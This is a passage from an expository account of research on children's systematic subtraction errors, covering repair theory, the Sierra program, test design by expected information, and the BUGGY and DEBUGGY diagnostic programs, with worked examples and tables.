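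They are not completely independent, though. A pupil who lines numbers up on the left will read 185 − 75 as 185 − 750, and in the leftmost column will have to take 7 from 1 with no column further left to borrow from. Brown and colleagues suggested that the first bug might then lead to a second, with the pupil borrowing in the other direction or taking the smaller digit from the larger. They regarded handling these interactions as a major challenge for the network.

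The larger difficulty is that someone has to find the deviations. The 1977 report offered no automatic way to generate them, because they depend on what the pupil is trying to do and not only on the form of the rules. VanLehn says that Burton and Brown had to analyse several thousand subtraction tests by hand to build a library of 104 bugs for a diagnostic program to match. Later programs assembled bugs from smaller parts, though someone still had to choose the parts. Langley and Ohlsson's program ACM made each faulty rule by combining any set of conditions with one action, so with ten possible conditions and ten possible actions it could represent 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, different bugs. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (2018), Feldman, Cho and colleagues likewise had a program infer how pupils wrongly combine basic skills, because hand-written lists don't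 extend to new topics or to errors that nobody has seen before.

### Describing a pupil by rules

Young and O'Shea wrote subtraction as a production system, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. The program keeps temporary notes in a working memory. On each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions match the notes and carries out the action of one of them. Rules don't call each other directly, but each action usually changes the notes, which makes other rules applicable.

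Du Boulay's version starts 74 − 28 with a single note, to process a column, which triggers a rule that reads the digits 4 and 8 into memory. A second rule compares them and adds a note that the bottom digit is greater. That note triggers a rule that sets the goal of borrowing, and the goal triggers two more rules, one that reduces the 7 to 6 and one that adds ten to the 4. Further rules find the difference between 14 and 8, write 6 and move one column to the left, where 6 − 2 = 4 completes the answer, 46.

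Removing single rules from this system reproduces some familiar bugs. Without the comparing rule, the program doesn't detect that the 8 is greater than the 4, so it never borrows. The rule for finding a difference still applies, because it needs only two digits in memory. It gives 8 − 4 = 4 and then 7 − 2 = 5, for an answer of 54, as a pupil with Smaller-From-Larger would write. Without the rule that reduces the next digit, the answer is 56, as in Borrow-No-Decrement. Brown and Burton needed a separate faulty version for each of these bugs, whereas Young and O'Shea only had to remove a rule.

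But the result for Smaller-From-Larger depends on how Young and O'Shea defined subtraction within a column. Goldwater (2010) drew attention to this choice in *Models of Arithmetic*, a lecture on their model. The action finds the absolute difference between two digits, regardless of which is on top. If it could only take the bottom digit from the top one, removing the comparing rule would leave the program stuck at 4 − 8. Young and O'Shea had in effect built the pupil's habit into the correct procedure, where the borrowing rules normally keep it from causing errors. Children may well think this way, but the matching answers don't establish that they do.

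Other errors need extra rules. Young and O'Shea added some for zeros, such as 0 − N = N and 0 − N = 0. A pupil could have carried the first over from addition, where 0 + N = N, and the second from multiplication, where 0 × N = 0. Goldwater asked whether these errors are faults of procedure or false number facts. An error that occurs for every N points to a rule, as with the multiplication error 0 × N = N.

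The lack of direct calls between rules has disadvantages too. To borrow across a row of zeros, the pupil has to move left to find a digit to reduce and then return to the column that needed the ten. In a procedural network, a sub-procedure that finishes returns control to the procedure that called it. VanLehn pointed out that production systems usually can't do this, so the rules need some other way to find the original column. On the other hand, a network is harder to infer from a pupil's work than a flat set of rules, because the written digits show the state of the problem, which is all that the rules respond to, but not which sub-procedure the pupil is carrying out.

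Brown and VanLehn objected more broadly that only some changes to the rules produce bugs that pupils have, and that Young and O'Shea had to choose which changes to make. For example, if the rule that writes the answer is removed, the imagined pupil works out every column but leaves the answer line empty. Brown and Burton's notation has the same weakness, because they wanted it to express any bug they found. Brown and VanLehn called the resulting catalogue "ad hoc (by design!)".

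Young and O'Shea thought the valuable part of their work was its account of how a pupil might have acquired each fault. For example, some pupils borrow in every column, whether or not they need to. Young and O'Shea represented these pupils by replacing the rule that decides when to borrow. They suggested that the teaching was to blame, because if pupils first do only problems without borrowing, and then only problems that require it, the exercises never show them how to tell when to borrow.

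## Predicting which bugs learners will have

A bug library compiled from older catalogues or by hand analysis contains only bugs that somebody has already noticed, and it doesn't explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. There are endless ways to alter a subtraction procedure, but by 1980 Brown's group had found only 89 bugs in pupils' work. They could usually explain how a pupil might have acquired a bug, but they could think of several plausible explanations for each one.

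Brown and VanLehn therefore looked for a small set of principles that would explain the bugs. They wanted their *repair theory* to generate every bug that pupils have and no others, and eventually to predict the bugs in skills that nobody had yet studied.

### Getting stuck and improvising

Repair theory starts with a pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of the procedure. On some problems, the incomplete procedure calls for a step the pupil can't carry out, such as taking one from a zero. Brown and VanLehn called this an *impasse*. A computer program would normally halt there, but a pupil taking a test usually improvises a way to carry on. They called the improvised action a *repair*.

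To work out which bugs would result, Brown and VanLehn wrote the standard method as twelve rules. Three of them start the work at the ones column and move it leftwards. The other nine are:

- *In each column:* if there is no bottom digit, copy the top one. If the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, borrow. Otherwise, subtract the bottom digit from the top one.
- *To borrow:* take one from the next column to the left. Then add ten to the current column.
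- *To take one from a column:* if its top digit is zero, follow the steps for a zero. Otherwise, reduce the digit by one.
- *For a zero:* change it to a 9. Then take one from the next column to the left.

They then deleted one rule at a time and ran the remaining rules. This was a precise way to list incomplete procedures, and they did not claim that pupils learn the whole method and later lose a rule.

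Suppose the missing rule is the one for when to borrow, and the problem is 425 − 283. The ones column gives 5 − 3 = 2 as usual. In the tens column the top digit is too small, but the only rule that still applies is the one for ordinary subtraction, so the procedure calls for 2 − 8. Young and O'Shea's program would have found the difference between the two digits and written 6. Brown and VanLehn's subtraction step can't take a larger digit from a smaller one, so the pupil is at an impasse. They considered four repairs:

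- *Skip the step.* The pupil leaves the tens column blank and goes on to 4 − 2, which produces a 2, a gap and another 2. This is the bug Blank-Instead-of-Borrow.
- *Quit.* The pupil abandons the problem, leaving only the 2 in the ones column. This is Doesn't-Borrow.
- *Swap the digits.* The pupil works out 8 − 2 instead and gets 262. This is Smaller-From-Larger.
- *Go back to counting.* A pupil who has two apples and must give away eight will end up with none, so the pupil writes 0 and gets 202. This is Zero-Instead-of-Borrow.

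A central assumption of the theory is that repairs don't depend on how the pupil got stuck, so the same four repairs should appear at other impasses. For example, a pupil solving 425 − 283 may lack the rule for adding ten. This pupil reduces the 4 to 3, returns to the tens column and still faces 2 − 8. The correct answer is 142, and the table compares the answers to this problem. An underscore marks a column left blank.

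| Repair | No rule for when to borrow | No rule for adding ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 2_2 (Blank-Instead-of-Borrow) | 1_2 (Blank-With-Borrow) |
| Quit | 2 (Doesn't-Borrow) | 2 (Doesn't-Borrow) |
| Swap | 262 (Smaller-From-Larger) | 162 (Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow) |
| Count | 202 (Zero-Instead-of-Borrow) | 102 (Zero-After-Borrow) |

Doesn't-Borrow appears in both columns, and only a crossed-out 4 on the paper would show which rule is missing. An investigator can therefore identify a pupil's bug correctly and still not know what the pupil needs to learn.

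### Bugs that need no repair, and bugs that need two

Some deletions never cause an impasse. A pupil who changes a zero to a 9 but lacks the rule for continuing the borrow into the next column can still carry out every remaining step. In 207 − 128, the pupil changes the 0 to 9 and works out 17 − 8 = 9, 9 − 2 = 7 and 2 − 1 = 1. The answer is 179, which is 100 too large. This bug is called Borrow-From-Zero. Deleting the rule for taking one from the next column also causes no impasse, and it produces the bug Borrow-No-Decrement.

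In other cases, the first repair leads to a second impasse. A pupil with no rule for zeros will get stuck trying to reduce a zero by one. One possible repair is to back up, giving up on the borrow and returning to the column that needed it. But the top digit there is still too small, so the pupil needs another repair.

VanLehn used backing up to explain a group of four bugs, all of which cause errors only when the pupil has to borrow from a zero. Two of them alter just the step of taking one from the zero, and the other two alter the treatment of the whole column. Within each pair, one pupil takes the smaller number from the larger and the other treats the result as 0. These are their answers to 207 − 169, which should be 38:

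| What the pupil repairs | Takes smaller from larger | Treats the result as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking 1 from the zero | 0 becomes 1; answer 58 | 0 stays 0; answer 48 |
| The ones column, 7 − 9, after backing up | writes 2; answer 42 | writes 0; answer 40 |

A bug library would need an entry for each of these four bugs, but in repair theory they all come from one missing subskill. VanLehn found a third-grader who used two of the four on successive problems.

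### Procedures that no pupil would follow

A theory that generated every possible procedure would include all the observed bugs but would be worthless, so Brown and VanLehn also counted a theory's false predictions. They could not treat every unobserved procedure as a false prediction, because they were still discovering new bugs, some very rare. Instead, they asked people experienced in diagnosing pupils' errors which procedures were too absurd ever to occur. They called these *star-bugs*, after linguists' practice of putting an asterisk before a sentence that no native speaker would say.

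Deleting the rule for reducing an ordinary digit by one produces a star-bug. The pupil still changes a zero to 9 when borrowing from it, but never reduces any other digit, and so writes 2787 for 3075 − 1298 (the correct answer is 1777). It is hard to believe that a pupil would know how to borrow from a zero but not from other digits, the easier case that teachers introduce first. Brown and VanLehn ruled out such deletions with the general principle that a rule can't be missing while a special case of it remains.

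Brown and VanLehn ruled out other absurd procedures with *critics*, which are checks that reject a repair if its result would look wrong. One critic blocks any repair that leaves a gap in the middle of the answer, and another blocks any that writes two digits in one column. They supposed that pupils learn these rules from watching their teachers work problems.

Brown and VanLehn needed the critic against gaps to block Blank-With-Borrow, which the experts judged to be a star-bug. But the critic also blocks Blank-Instead-of-Borrow, which pupils do have. They could have kept the real bug by supposing that only some pupils have this critic, but they decided against it because they could then have switched the critic on or off to suit each bug. They tentatively suggested that pupils learn to borrow before they have noticed that answers never contain gaps, whereas a pupil who knows enough to produce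 the star-bug would have noticed.

The main objection to the theory is that Brown and VanLehn chose the critics and repairs by hand and could have chosen them to fit the data. They took the objection seriously and tried to constrain their choices by requiring that every repair be available at every impasse. For instance, a pupil who runs out of bottom digits in 7654 − 31 may go on subtracting the 3 and get 4323. To generate this bug, they added a repair in which the pupil looks to the right for a usable digit. But a pupil who used the same repair when unable to take one from a zero would take it from the column that needed the borrow, which no pupil has been seen to do. Brown and VanLehn therefore had to show that an existing critic blocked this use of the repair.

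Critics also had to both block repairs and cause impasses. In 504 − 108, for example, a pupil might change the zero to 10 when borrowing across it but forget to reduce it to 9. The tens column then gives 10 − 0 = 10, and the critic against two-digit entries causes an impasse. The pupil can write both digits anyway and get 3106, or carry the 1 as in addition and get 406. Brown and VanLehn had observed both bugs.

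### How many bugs repair theory generated

The twelve rules, with their repairs and critics, produced 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were bugs observed in pupils, ten were plausible but not yet observed, one was a star-bug and one was the correct method. The theory therefore did not predict 68 of the 89 known bugs. But Brown and VanLehn reported that six of its predictions were found in pupils' work between September and December 1979, and they expected to find the remaining ten.

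They could have improved the fit considerably by assuming that pupils could also get stuck under any of nine extra conditions, such as a zero on top or two equal digits. The number of known bugs they generated then rose to 43. But they had picked the nine conditions to fit the data, and the total number of procedures generated rose to about 180, an unknown number of them absurd. They left this extension out of the theory.

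One of the bugs it would have added is Diff-0-N=N, in which the pupil writes the bottom digit whenever the top one is zero, as in 80 − 27 = 67. Brown and VanLehn suggested that a pupil discovers that you can't take one *from* a zero and wrongly concludes that you can't borrow *for* a zero either. This would explain why, in their records, pupils with Diff-0-N=N were more likely to also have Borrow-Across-Zero than Borrow-From-Zero, even though Borrow-From-Zero was much more common by itself. If Diff-0-N=N begins with an impasse at a zero, it should accompany bugs that repair such an impasse, and Borrow-From-Zero usually involves no impasse. They had few cases and offered the explanation as tentative, but a list of bugs alone can't explain such a pattern.

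### Learning the procedure from lessons

Brown and VanLehn regarded deletion as the weakest part of the theory. It could list incomplete procedures but couldn't explain how pupils came to have them. For his 1983 report, VanLehn largely replaced it with a program called Sierra, which builds a subtraction procedure from the worked examples in textbooks.

Sierra takes the lessons in the order of the textbook and ignores the written explanations. As VanLehn (1990), in *Two Pseudo-Students*, described it, the program learns from each lesson in four steps:

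1. It follows a worked example as far as its current procedure allows.
2. It finds the smallest gap that it would have to fill to account for the rest of the example.
3. It compares the gaps from several examples and forms a generalisation that covers them all.
4. It adds this to its procedure as a new subprocedure.

Each lesson may add only one new branch, an alternative for what to do in some situation. Without such a limit, Sierra could treat every example as a special case and never settle on a general method. If several generalisations fit the examples, Sierra follows each separately, as if different pupils had understood the lesson differently. It then runs the resulting procedures on a subtraction test, with impasses and repairs much as in the earlier theory.

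The bug Always-Borrow-Left, which Buswell had listed in 1926, shows how a correct lesson can lead to a wrong procedure. The textbooks introduced borrowing with only two-column problems. In 65 − 19, the pupil takes one from the 6, which is both the next digit to the left and the leftmost digit, so the lesson doesn't show which of the two to borrow from when a problem has more columns.

In a later version of this explanation, *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) supposed that the pupil remembers both descriptions. The pupil then gets stuck on 365 − 109, because no column fits both. Dropping "next to the left" gives Always-Borrow-Left and the answer 166. Dropping "leftmost" gives the correct answer, 256. If the pupil skips the step and takes nothing from either column, the answer is 266. VanLehn printed the test of one pupil who had done all three.

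Other bugs arise because textbooks seldom include certain examples. Pupils learn to borrow when the top digit is smaller and not to when it is larger, but they rarely see a lesson about equal digits. Some decide that equal digits also require a borrow, and write 410 for 75 − 25. Another large group of bugs arises because the test includes problems that pupils haven't reached in class, such as those that require borrowing from a zero.

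The two-column lessons also fit a third description, that the pupil should always take one from the tens column. A pupil who believed this would write 265 for 365 − 190, adding ten to the 6 and then taking one from the same digit. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, noted that nobody had seen a pupil do this and that his experts thought no pupil would. He used this to argue against the common belief that children learn arithmetic from their teacher's explanations. In a two-column problem, the teacher would most naturally say "the tens column", so pupils who relied on the words should make this error. He also cited Badre, who wrote a 1972 program for learning arithmetic from a textbook and found that the books of the time gave worked examples but never stated the general method.

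Explaining some bugs still required deletion. VanLehn pointed out that textbooks teach borrowing across a zero as a single unit, so when a pupil with Borrow-From-Zero does only half of it, the reason can't be that the other half comes in a later lesson. The pupil must have missed or forgotten part of the lesson.

### How well Sierra did

VanLehn compared Sierra's bugs with those found in the tests of 1,147 pupils. The table shows the results alongside those of the 1980 theory and leaves out the correct method.

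| | Repair theory, 1980 | Sierra, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs at the time | 89 | 76 |
| Known bugs generated | 21 | 25 |
| Known bugs missed | 68 | 51 |
| Plausible bugs not observed | 10 | 17 |
| Star-bugs generated | 1 | 7 |

The totals of known bugs differ because VanLehn no longer counted certain variants separately. On his stricter count, the 1980 theory generated 12 of the observed bugs and Young and O'Shea's rules generated 10. Sierra's 25 is about twice as many as either. However, Young and O'Shea worked from a shorter list of bugs and might have covered more if they had known of them.

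VanLehn considered the seven star-bugs more damaging than the 51 misses. Pupils may acquire the missing bugs in some other way, which a later theory could add, but adding to the theory would not remove its false predictions. Sierra did worse than the earlier theory by that standard, since one in seven of its predictions was absurd, compared with about one in thirty before. This was partly because Sierra could not represent the instruction to do the same thing in every column, so some of its simulated pupils worked only the first and last columns.

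The theory also helped to find bugs that were missing from the library. VanLehn and two other analysts had gone through all the children's tests and believed that few bugs remained to be found. To describe Sierra's answers, VanLehn had to add 44 new bugs to the diagnostic program's library. When he ran the program on the tests again, it found six of the new bugs, which the analysts had missed because they hadn't thought of them. Two of the six appeared in seven tests each.

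One of the six was Only-Do-Units, in which the pupil answers the ones column and stops. The single star-bug that repair theory generated in 1980 was almost the same, a pupil who borrows perfectly but works only the ones column. Brown and VanLehn had called it utterly unlikely. Only-Do-Units is a reason to be wary of the experts' judgement, though it doesn't quite refute them, because they found it incredible that such a pupil would have mastered borrowing. VanLehn admitted that this kind of judgement was less objective than data on observed bugs. The theory's score depends on it, since every procedure that experts wrongly call absurd counts as a false prediction.

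Sierra did worse at predicting a pupil's full set of bugs. Many pupils have several bugs at once, and the 1,147 tests contained 134 different bugs or combinations of bugs. Sierra generated only 11 of these exactly, mainly because so many pupils also had a bug that it couldn't produce.

Other figures are higher. In 1985, VanLehn could describe 66 of 78 known bugs, or 85%, by simple visible features of a problem, such as a zero on top, so he estimated that an ideal theory of learning from examples could account for that many. He called this reasoning weak, and the estimate shows only what might be possible. In 1990, he reported that Sierra had modelled between 52% and 85% of pupils' bugs, depending on how one compared the two sets of diagnoses. The 33% from 1983 is based on counting each kind of bug once, however rare, so giving more weight to common bugs could produce a very different figure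 from the same results.

A better test would be to change the lessons. If Always-Borrow-Left comes from teaching borrowing only with two-column problems, it should become rarer when the first lesson on borrowing includes three-column problems. VanLehn proposed experiments of this kind in 1985, but he called his predictions "suspiciously crisp" and expected some surprises.

### What pupils understand about number

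Both theories treat the pupil as someone who manipulates digits without thinking about the quantities they stand for. VanLehn argued that even if children know a good deal about numbers, this knowledge seldom affects their errors. A pupil who understood borrowing as an exchange of one ten for ten ones would know that, when the tens column has a zero, they must first exchange a hundred for ten tens. Many pupils who meet this difficulty for the first time use a repair instead.

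He also cited Lauren Resnick, a psychologist who interviewed pupils taught with coins and blocks. Some could subtract with the blocks and knew how blocks correspond to written digits, but didn't connect subtracting with blocks to subtracting on paper. They connected the two easily when someone took them through both methods together, step by step. This suggests that the pupils had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in written work, which is enough for VanLehn's purpose.

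By 1990 VanLehn had narrowed the claim to pupils who learn the steps without understanding what they mean. He left meaningful learning out of his model, Sierra, because he assumed it leads only to correct procedures.

One of his own examples counts against that assumption. A pupil with Borrow-Unit-Difference borrows only as much as the column needs. In 86 − 29, the pupil adds 3 to the 6 to make 9, takes 3 from the 8, and gets 30. VanLehn traced this bug to lessons with money. A child who has six pennies and must pay nine takes three more from the bank and gives it three dimes in return. The child understands that borrowing is a fair exchange and has forgotten only that a dime is worth more than a penny.

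Only one of the 1,147 pupils had this bug, so it hardly affects the totals. It was one of the 12 bugs that VanLehn could not describe by the visible features of a problem. He could suggest an origin for five of the 12 and said the other seven baffled him.

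## Choosing problems that separate rival explanations

Suppose a pupil writes 35 for 42 − 17, where the correct answer is 25. A pupil with Smaller-From-Larger would subtract 2 from 7 to get 5 and 1 from 4 to get 3, and write 35. A pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement would add ten to the 2 and subtract 7 from 12 to get 5, but leave the 4 as it was, and also write 35. The teacher can't tell from this answer which bug the pupil has. The problem 43 − 17 would distinguish them, because a pupil with Smaller-From-Larger would write 34 and a pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement would write 36.

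The problem 42 − 17 can't separate Smaller-From-Larger from Borrow-No-Decrement because 2 and 7 differ by 5. In a borrowing column with top digit *t* and bottom digit *b*, Smaller-From-Larger gives *b* − *t*, and Borrow-No-Decrement gives 10 + *t* − *b*, or 10 − (*b* − *t*). The two are equal only when *b* − *t* = 5. Neither bug changes the next column, so a longer problem separates them only if the digits in at least one borrowing column don't differ by 5. Of the 45 possible borrowing columns, five can't separate them: 0 over 5, 1 over 6, 2 over 7, 3 over 8 and 4 over 9.

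Brown and colleagues described the harm such a coincidence can do. A pupil called Max writes 253 for 437 − 284, and his teacher tells him that he forgot to take one from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max has the Smaller-From-Larger bug and never borrowed. The explanation makes no sense to him, and he decides he must be stupid. The only column in his problem that requires borrowing is 3 − 8, where both bugs give 5. If the teacher had set 437 − 274, Max would have written 243, whereas a pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement would have written 263.

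### Building a test

An investigator who has a list of possible bugs, and a program that can simulate them, can look for such coincidences before any pupil sees the test:

1. List the candidate procedures, including the correct one.
2. Run every candidate on every problem that might go into the test.
3. For each problem, group the candidates that give the same answer.
4. Pick the problem that splits the candidates best, then look for another that splits the groups still tied.

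A standard measure from information theory makes "best" precise. Let *p(a)* be the total probability of all the candidates that give the answer *a*. If pupils follow their procedures exactly, the information that the investigator can expect from a problem is

*I* = −Σ *p(a)* log₂ *p(a)*,

where the sum runs over the different answers. The unit is the bit, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely candidates. A problem that every candidate answers alike is worth nothing, and one that separates eight equally likely candidates completely is worth 3 bits.

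The table applies this to the correct method and seven bugs, each with a probability of 1/8. On 42 − 17, five candidates give 25, two give 35 and one gives 30. The expected information is (5/8 × 0.68) + (2/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 3), or about 1.30 bits.

| Procedure | 58 − 32 | 42 − 17 | 43 − 17 | 365 − 109 | 306 − 138 | 4306 − 1138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 26 | 25 | 26 | 256 | 168 | 3168 |
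| Smaller-From-Larger | 26 | 35 | 34 | 264 | 232 | 3232 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 26 | 35 | 36 | 266 | 278 | 3278 |
| Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow | 26 | 25 | 24 | 254 | 162 | 3162 |
| Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | 26 | 30 | 30 | 260 | 200 | 3200 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 26 | 25 | 26 | 256 | 78 | 3078 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | 26 | 25 | 26 | 256 | 268 | 3268 |
| Always-Borrow-Left | 26 | 25 | 26 | 166 | 78 | 1278 |
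| **Expected information (bits)** | 0 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

How useful a problem is also depends on the problems already set. After 306 − 138, only Borrow-Across-Zero and Always-Borrow-Left can still be tied, because both give 78. They also agree on 43 − 17, so that problem would now add nothing, although it would provide 2 bits of information by itself. The problem to set next is 365 − 109, which separates them.

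The last problem in the table separates all eight candidates, but a slip could still mislead the investigator. A pupil who forgets to reduce the 3 in 4306 gets 3268, the same answer that Borrow-From-Zero gives. Allowing for slips lowers the expected information, because the investigator has to subtract the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the pupil's procedure were known. A practical test therefore needs several problems with the same structure and different digits. The candidates also needn't be equally probable. Giving a much more common bug a higher probability makes the formula favour problems that separate it from its rivals.

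Burton later wrote IDEBUGGY, a program that chose problems while the pupil was working. It kept a set of diagnoses that fitted the pupil's answers so far and tried to construct a problem on which each would give a different answer. Such a problem doesn't always exist, so the program searched for a limited time and then set the best problem it had found. Pupils sometimes had to wait too long for the next problem, but the program could reach a diagnosis with far fewer problems than a fixed test.

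Another way is to work out a general description of the problems that separate two explanations. *The Generation of 'Critical Problems' by Abstract Interpretations of Student Models* (Evertsz, 1989) presented a program that takes two rival sets of production rules and describes the problems on which their answers differ. For Smaller-From-Larger and Borrow-No-Decrement, these would be the problems with at least one column that requires borrowing and whose digits don't differ by 5. The program can ignore the intermediate steps of both procedures because it compares only their answers.

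No problem can separate certain pairs of bugs. Brown and colleagues imagined a pupil who adds each column without carrying, counts the carries that were due, and writes the count at the front of the answer. For 38 + 46, this pupil gets 4 and 7, puts a 1 in front, and writes 174. Another pupil writes the carry to the left of the next top digit, turning the 3 into 13, then adds 13 + 4 = 17 and also writes 174. These two bugs always produce the same answers, so to tell them apart the teacher would have to watch the pupil work or ask for an explanation.

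### Correct answers as evidence

A bug predicts which problems a pupil will get right as well as the wrong answers, so a correct answer can rule out a rival bug. If a pupil writes 78 for 306 − 138, both Borrow-Across-Zero and Always-Borrow-Left fit. If the same pupil then correctly answers 256 for 365 − 109, Always-Borrow-Left is ruled out, because it predicts 166. A test made up entirely of problems with zeros in the top number could fail to separate the two bugs, however many problems it included.

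But a correct answer is evidence against a bug only if the bug would have produced a wrong one. Vermeulen, Béguin and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Characteristics of Diagnostic Items for Bridging Errors in Multi-Digit Subtraction*, left problems such as 82 − 27 out of their test for this reason. A pupil with Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow reduces the tens correctly and takes 2 from 7, but still gets the right answer, 55, because the digits in the ones column again differ by 5.

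Vermeulen and colleagues also had to consider whether pupils would use the faulty procedure. They were looking for errors that arise when pupils subtract the tens and the ones separately, but pupils solve some problems in other ways. In 76 − 48, a pupil may take away 50 and add back 2. In 73 − 67, a pupil may count up from 67. The designers therefore avoided 8 and 9 as ones digits and kept the two numbers more than ten apart. The expected-information formula doesn't account for these other methods, because it assumes that each pupil uses one of the listed procedures on every problem.

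They gave their problems to 264 third-graders in 12 Dutch schools and measured how strongly each type of problem brought out the errors. Problems like 1000 − 680 brought them out most strongly, and problems like 1000 − 20 least. Multiple-choice problems brought them out more strongly than open ones, which is unsurprising because the wrong options were those same errors. A pupil whose answer isn't among the options has to choose another, and may then appear to have a bug that they don't have.

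### The BUGGY game

A teacher with a real pupil has no table of candidate bugs, and has to think of the candidates as well as choose the problems. Brown and colleagues built a computer game, BUGGY, in which teachers could practise both. The program picks a bug and shows one problem with the wrong answer the bug produces. The players then type in their own problems, and the program answers them as a pupil with that bug would, by running the procedural network with the fault switched in.

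When the players thought they had found the bug, they typed a description of it. The program stored these descriptions but couldn't interpret them, so it checked the players by giving them five new problems to answer as the simulated pupil would. They succeeded only if all five answers matched the pupil's. To choose the five, the program generated a wide range of problems and tried to find three that a pupil with the bug would get wrong and two that the pupil would get right. Brown and colleagues had also written a routine that worked out which bugs were still possible and chose problems to distinguish between them. They dropped it because it was slow and the simpler method caught players' mistakes surprisingly well.

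One team of teachers first saw a pupil answer 17 + 5 with 13. They asked for 18 + 6 and got 15, then asked for 43 + 79 and got 23. They decided that whenever a column added up to more than 9, the pupil added the total's two digits and wrote down the result. In 17 + 5, the ones column gives 12, and 1 + 2 = 3. In 43 + 79, the columns give 12 and 11, which become 3 and 2. Their rule reproduced all three answers.

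The first check problem was 21 + 39. The team's rule gave 51, but the simulated pupil answered 15. The team then set more problems, with a greater range of numbers, and the pupil answered 21 for 51 + 1707. That answer made the bug obvious, since the pupil was adding all the digits regardless of their columns. The team's second description passed the check.

Brown and colleagues blamed the team for setting problems too similar to the first example. This is true of 18 + 6. The team's rule and the real one always give the same answer when the ones column adds up to ten or more and the only digit in the tens column is a 1, so the answer of 15 couldn't help the team tell them apart. The team was unlucky with 43 + 79, because the two rules also give the same answer when the ones column carries and the tens digits add up to 11, as 4 and 7 do. About nine in ten additions of two two-digit numbers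 would have exposed the mistake.

Another player saw the simulated pupil answer 23 + 6 with 236. All of his own problems had the shorter number at the bottom, and he concluded that the pupil wrote the bottom number after the top one. When the check put an 8 above a 12, he answered 812, but the pupil's answer was 128. The pupil always attached the single digit to the end of the longer number, even when the single digit was on top.

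Both the team and this player settled on one explanation and then set problems whose answers were bound to fit it. Brown and colleagues recommended a technique from medicine, differential diagnosis, in which the investigator always keeps at least two explanations in mind and chooses problems that separate them. Later versions of the game put a price on each problem to encourage players to choose carefully.

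The check problems were needed partly because the players' descriptions were vague. One player wrote that the pupil "does not like zero in the bottom", when the pupil wrote zero whenever zero was subtracted from a number. Another wrote "random errors in carryover" about a pupil who carried only when the next column of the top number was blank. Neither description was precise enough to predict the pupil's next answer. But a player might understand a bug without being able to describe it, and could show this by answering the check problems as the pupil would.

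### Trying the game on student teachers

Brown and colleagues tested the game on 24 students training to be teachers at Lesley College in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The students were unpaid volunteers who played in pairs for about an hour and a half, and most pairs worked on at least six bugs. Each student took one version of a written test before playing and a second version afterwards, and half the students took each version first. None of the bugs on a student's second test had come up in their game.

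Each test showed the work of ten imaginary pupils, with four solved additions or subtractions apiece. For seven pupils, a single faulty rule produced all four answers. The other three had made unrelated errors. The students had to explain each pupil's errors or call them random. The table gives the students' 168 responses on each test about the seven pupils who followed a rule.

| Student's response | Before playing | After playing |
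|---|---|---|
| A rule that explained all the errors | 55 | 75 |
| A rule that fitted but left some errors unexplained | 18 | 24 |
| A rule that at least one answer contradicted | 27 | 13 |
| "Random" | 16 | 7 |
| No attempt | 52 | 49 |

Complete explanations rose from about 33% of responses to 45% (*p* = 0.048). Contradicted rules fell by half (*p* = 0.02), as did wrong verdicts of "random" (*p* = 0.047). All 24 students wrote that they had gained something of value. Several said they had learned that a child's errors may come from the child's own logical method rather than from carelessness.

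The results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. No comparison group took both tests without playing, so practice on the first test may explain some or all of the improvement. The significance tests were one-tailed, which allowed only for a change in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would raise the first *p*-value to about 0.1. The analysis also treated the 168 responses as independent, although each student gave seven of them and had learned alongside a partner.

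For the pupils with unrelated errors, correct verdicts of "random" rose from 9 to 13 out of 72, but the number of rules that explained only some of the errors also rose, from 15 to 22. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the students had become more sensitive to patterns. It could equally mean that they had become more likely to see patterns that weren't there. Neither change was statistically significant.

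The tests also didn't measure how well the students chose problems, because the problems were already on the page. Recent work on AI tutors suggests that being able to recognise a misconception in finished work doesn't guarantee being able to draw one out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, tested 17 AI models on both. In some tasks the models received all the evidence about a learner and had to make a teaching decision. In others they had to tutor a simulated learner through a conversation, without seeing the description of the learner's misconception. The models were generally capable at making teaching decisions but fell short of professional standards at tutoring, and their ranking changed between the two. The tutoring tasks also required the models to explain and encourage, so poor diagnosis may account for only part of the gap.

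## Finding the procedure that reproduces a whole test

Once a pupil has finished a well-chosen test, the investigator has a page of answers and a library of perhaps a hundred bugs. Pupils often have several bugs at once, and most also make slips, so a program cannot rely on running each bug separately on the test and picking the one that gives exactly the pupil's answers.

A program can't find a compound bug by adding up the errors that each bug causes alone, because bugs interfere with each other. VanLehn gives the example of a pupil with both Smaller-From-Larger and a bug called 0−N=0, in which the pupil writes 0 when subtracting anything from zero.

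| Procedure | 50 − 28 | 712 − 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 22 | 656 |
| 0−N=0 | 30 | 706 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 38 | 744 |
| Both bugs | 30 | 744 |

In 712 − 56, a pupil whose only bug is 0−N=0 borrows for the ones column. This changes the 1 in the tens column to 0, so the pupil writes 0 for 0 − 5. A pupil who also has Smaller-From-Larger never borrows, so the 1 stays and 0−N=0 has no effect. In 50 − 28, both bugs apply to the ones column, and the pupil gets 30 only if they use 0−N=0 there.

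Brown and Burton's first diagnostic program, called BUGGY like the game, treated every pair of bugs as a separate bug. Its library of 55 bugs gave about 3,000 pairs. Before any pupil took the test, the program worked out the answers that each bug or pair would produce and arranged them in a tree. The tree began with the first problem and had a branch for each different answer. Each branch led to the second problem, and so on, until ideally only one diagnosis was left. To diagnose a pupil, the program followed the branches that matched the pupil's answers. If a slip put it on the wrong branch, it searched for the path that required the fewest slips.

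A microcomputer of the time could easily follow the tree, though building it took a larger machine. But when Burton analysed tests by hand, he found pupils with four bugs at once. To diagnose them, BUGGY would have needed about nine million combinations and a tree with trillions of nodes.

### How DEBUGGY searched

Burton's next program, DEBUGGY (1982), built combinations only as it needed them for a particular pupil, and could diagnose four or five bugs together. In VanLehn's description, it worked as follows:

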